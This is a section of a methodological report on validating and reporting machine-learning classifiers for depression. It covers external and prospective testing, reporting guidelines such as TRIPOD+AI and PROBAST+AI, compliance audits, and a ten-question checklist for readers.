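### New centres and ordinary patients

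External validation tests whether the network relies on shortcuts specific to the original hospitals. New centres run the finished network without retraining it. If they adjust the cut-off for local participants, they should report the results before and after the adjustment. External validation takes time because each hospital needs its own approvals and interviewers trained to the same standard.

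One good result on external data does not show that a classifier will be accurate at every hospital. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation".

The last step is a prospective study in the setting where doctors would use the classifier. Researchers invite everyone who meets the entry criteria during a set period, so they cannot choose convenient participants. They run the classifier before anyone knows the diagnosis and hide its output from the interviewers. They count failed scans, so they cannot discard difficult recordings afterwards. This step is the most expensive because it requires the recruitment numbers in the last column of the table. An accurate classifier may still not improve care if doctors ignore it or trust it too much, and only a randomised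 trial can test whether it does.

### What the paper should report

The paper should give the pooled confusion matrix and a confidence interval for every score. It should also report every value tried in a sweep, the results for several random seeds, a paired test for each ablation and a calibration check.

Researchers could supply the data for nearly all of this in one file, with one row per test participant giving the centre, the fold, the diagnosis and the probability predicted by each version of the network. Readers could then calculate any score, interval or paired test themselves. Privacy rules may require researchers to replace the names of centres with codes.

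Two baselines help readers judge whether the network is useful. One is a model given only age, sex, centre and head movement (or signal quality, in an EEG or fNIRS study). In the ENIGMA benchmark, a model given only the cohort would have beaten every classifier. The other is a linear model trained on the same recordings, with the same number of tuning trials as the network.

### What the guidelines require

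Four guidelines cover different stages of this work.

| Guideline | Purpose | When it applies to a depression classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting how researchers built or tested a prediction model | A paper that introduces a new network |
| STARD-AI | Reporting how accurately a test detects a condition | A comparison of a finished classifier with interviews |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early use in patient care, including safety and how people work with the system | A first trial in which doctors see the output |
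| PROBAST+AI | Judging the quality of a model and the risk of bias in its scores | A review of any study that builds or tests a model |

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems. Researchers must justify the sample size, describe the tuning, report performance with confidence intervals, and provide enough detail for others to run the model. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not measure quality. Researchers can still comply if they accurately describe a serious flaw in their study, or state that it had no protocol or registration. The main checklist also has no item for the score of every setting in a sweep, results with several seeds, or a confusion matrix.

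STARD-AI is the newest of the four. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the final version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. Depression classifiers do not fall clearly under either STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI, because they give a probability but also act as a diagnostic test. The earlier plan for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, recommends TRIPOD when a study mainly aims to develop, validate or update a model that predicts an individual's probability of a condition.

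*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Several match errors described in this report. Reviewers use these to check whether the sample was large enough, whether the researchers avoided leakage and repeated every development step within each round of cross-validation, and whether they assessed calibration and tested on data without artificial balancing.

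Reviewers judge applicability separately from bias, so a careful comparison of patients with healthy volunteers could have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about whether its results apply in a clinic.

PROBAST+AI is more lenient than the steps above in one respect: reviewers may rate the risk of bias as low without an external test if the researchers developed the model on a large dataset and validated it internally, and the study did well in the other areas. That could be a mistake for depression, because even the classifiers in the large ENIGMA benchmark fell to near chance on held-out cohorts.

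### How well studies comply

The closest recent audit, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), covers brain and spine imaging rather than psychiatry. It examined 91 studies from 2025 that applied machine learning to MRI or CT scans in areas relevant to neurosurgery, such as tumours and stroke.

| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the model on external data | 69 of 91 (76%) |
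| Reported calibration | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| Compared the model with human experts | 17 of 91 (19%) |
| Compared it with human experts, classification studies only | 1 of 26 (4%) |
| Fully followed the reporting guidelines | 0 of 91 |

External validation is probably less common in the field as a whole than in the studies Sulaimanov and colleagues reviewed, because they searched for papers that mentioned terms such as "external validation", "bias" or "data leakage", which favours researchers who think about these problems. They rated the risk of leakage as low in 93 percent of the studies, but they had to rely on the published descriptions. They also checked compliance in six broad areas instead of item by item.

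An older review of mental health research, *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found worse problems. It rated the analysis as having a high risk of bias in 139 of 153 studies and a low risk in only five. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) updates an earlier system for scoring how completely a paper reports a prediction model, which should make it easier to compare fields.

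### Options for groups that cannot recruit thousands

A small research group can publish its finished model and let others test it, as Flint and colleagues recommend. This takes little work if the group includes the code that prepares the recordings. Without that code, another hospital would test a slightly different classifier.

Groups can also form a consortium. Twenty centres with 25 patients and 25 controls each would together have 1,000 people, and could hold out each centre in turn. They should agree on the interview, the scanning protocol and the ratio of patients to controls before recruiting, to avoid the kind of shortcut found in ENIGMA.

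In a blind competition, the organisers keep the test diagnoses secret and score every team's predictions. The teams cannot tune their classifiers on the test group, but the winner still benefits from luck. If 49 teams entered classifiers that all had a true accuracy of 61 percent and the test group had 300 people, the winning score would be about six points too high on average, assuming the teams' errors were independent. The organisers should therefore test the winner on a second hidden group.

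Preregistration takes only planning time. Before the analysis, researchers publish which score will be the main one, the rules for excluding recordings and the settings they will try. This works best with new data. With a public dataset, they may already know which methods did well, so results from the test participants can influence their plan even if they have never run the analysis themselves.

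Pretraining reduces the number of patients needed for training. A network first learns general patterns from thousands of recordings without using diagnoses, and researchers then adjust it on their small labelled sample. They have to check that nobody in the test group was also in the large dataset. Pretraining does not enlarge the test group, so it does not make the measured accuracy more precise.

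### What a small study can claim

Small hospitals and doctoral projects, where new ideas often start, could still meet most of these standards, because few of the steps require many participants. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in a score, from imprecision, the wide interval that comes from a small test group. Researchers with only 50 participants can avoid most bias and report the imprecision.

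Such a study can establish that patients tolerate a new recording method, or that a signal distinguishes its patients from its controls better than chance. It can also give a rough accuracy if it reports the interval. It cannot show that one network is two points better than another or that a classifier is ready for a clinic. Jentsch and colleagues set a reasonable example by using the word "feasibility" in their title, reporting the lower AUCs in the abstract and describing the accuracy as modest.

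Small studies can also refute claims of high accuracy. If a published network has a reported accuracy of 95 percent and a hospital finds that it labels 40 of 50 new people correctly, the upper end of the confidence interval is 89 percent, which is good evidence that the published figure does not hold there. If 20 small groups each tested the same network on 25 patients and 25 controls, their combined results would estimate its average recall and specificity to within about six percentage points, even with the variation between centres assumed earlier. That would be more useful than 20 new networks, each tested on 50 people.

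### A ten-minute checklist

A paper can follow many of the recommendations above and still contain inconsistent figures. *Advancing Early Detection of Major Depressive Disorder* (Mansoor and Ansari, 2025) reports 89 percent accuracy for a deep network on fMRI scans from 600 patients and 600 controls. It gives confidence intervals, compares models with McNemar's test and reports 86 percent accuracy on 200 people from another source.

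They report that the network detected early depression 15 percent better than the DSM-5 criteria, but those criteria define the diagnosis. They also state that it identified 78 percent of the people who became depressed among 150 healthy participants followed for two years, with a confidence interval of 71 to 85 percent. An interval that narrow would require nearly all 150 to have become depressed. If 15 had, and the network had identified 12, the interval would run from 55 to 93 percent. It is also unclear how they followed anyone for two years, since they state that all their data came from public, de-identified datasets.

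If a paper fails the questions below about splitting, preparation or tuning, its reported accuracy may be far too high, and a large sample will not correct this.

1. Who are the controls? If they are all healthy volunteers, the accuracy does not apply to a clinic.
2. How many patients and how many controls did the researchers test? Count people, not windows or slices, and calculate the margin for recall from the patients alone.
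3. What would a trivial rule score? Compare the accuracy with the share of the larger group, and check whether the groups differ in age, sex or hospital.
4. Is all of each person's data on one side of the split? If the paper does not say so, treat the accuracy as unproven.
5. Did the researchers split the data before they selected features or created extra examples?
6. Which people did they use to choose the settings and the epoch? They should not be the people who produced the reported score.
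7. How many versions did they try? Count the rows in every sweep, ablation and comparison table, and be wary if the paper reports only the best.
8. Do the scores fit together? Accuracy should equal recall times the share of patients plus specificity times the share of controls.
9. How much better is the network than a tuned linear model, and is the gap larger than the margin of error?
10. Has anyone tested the finished model at a hospital that supplied no training data? If so, use that accuracy instead of the one in the abstract.
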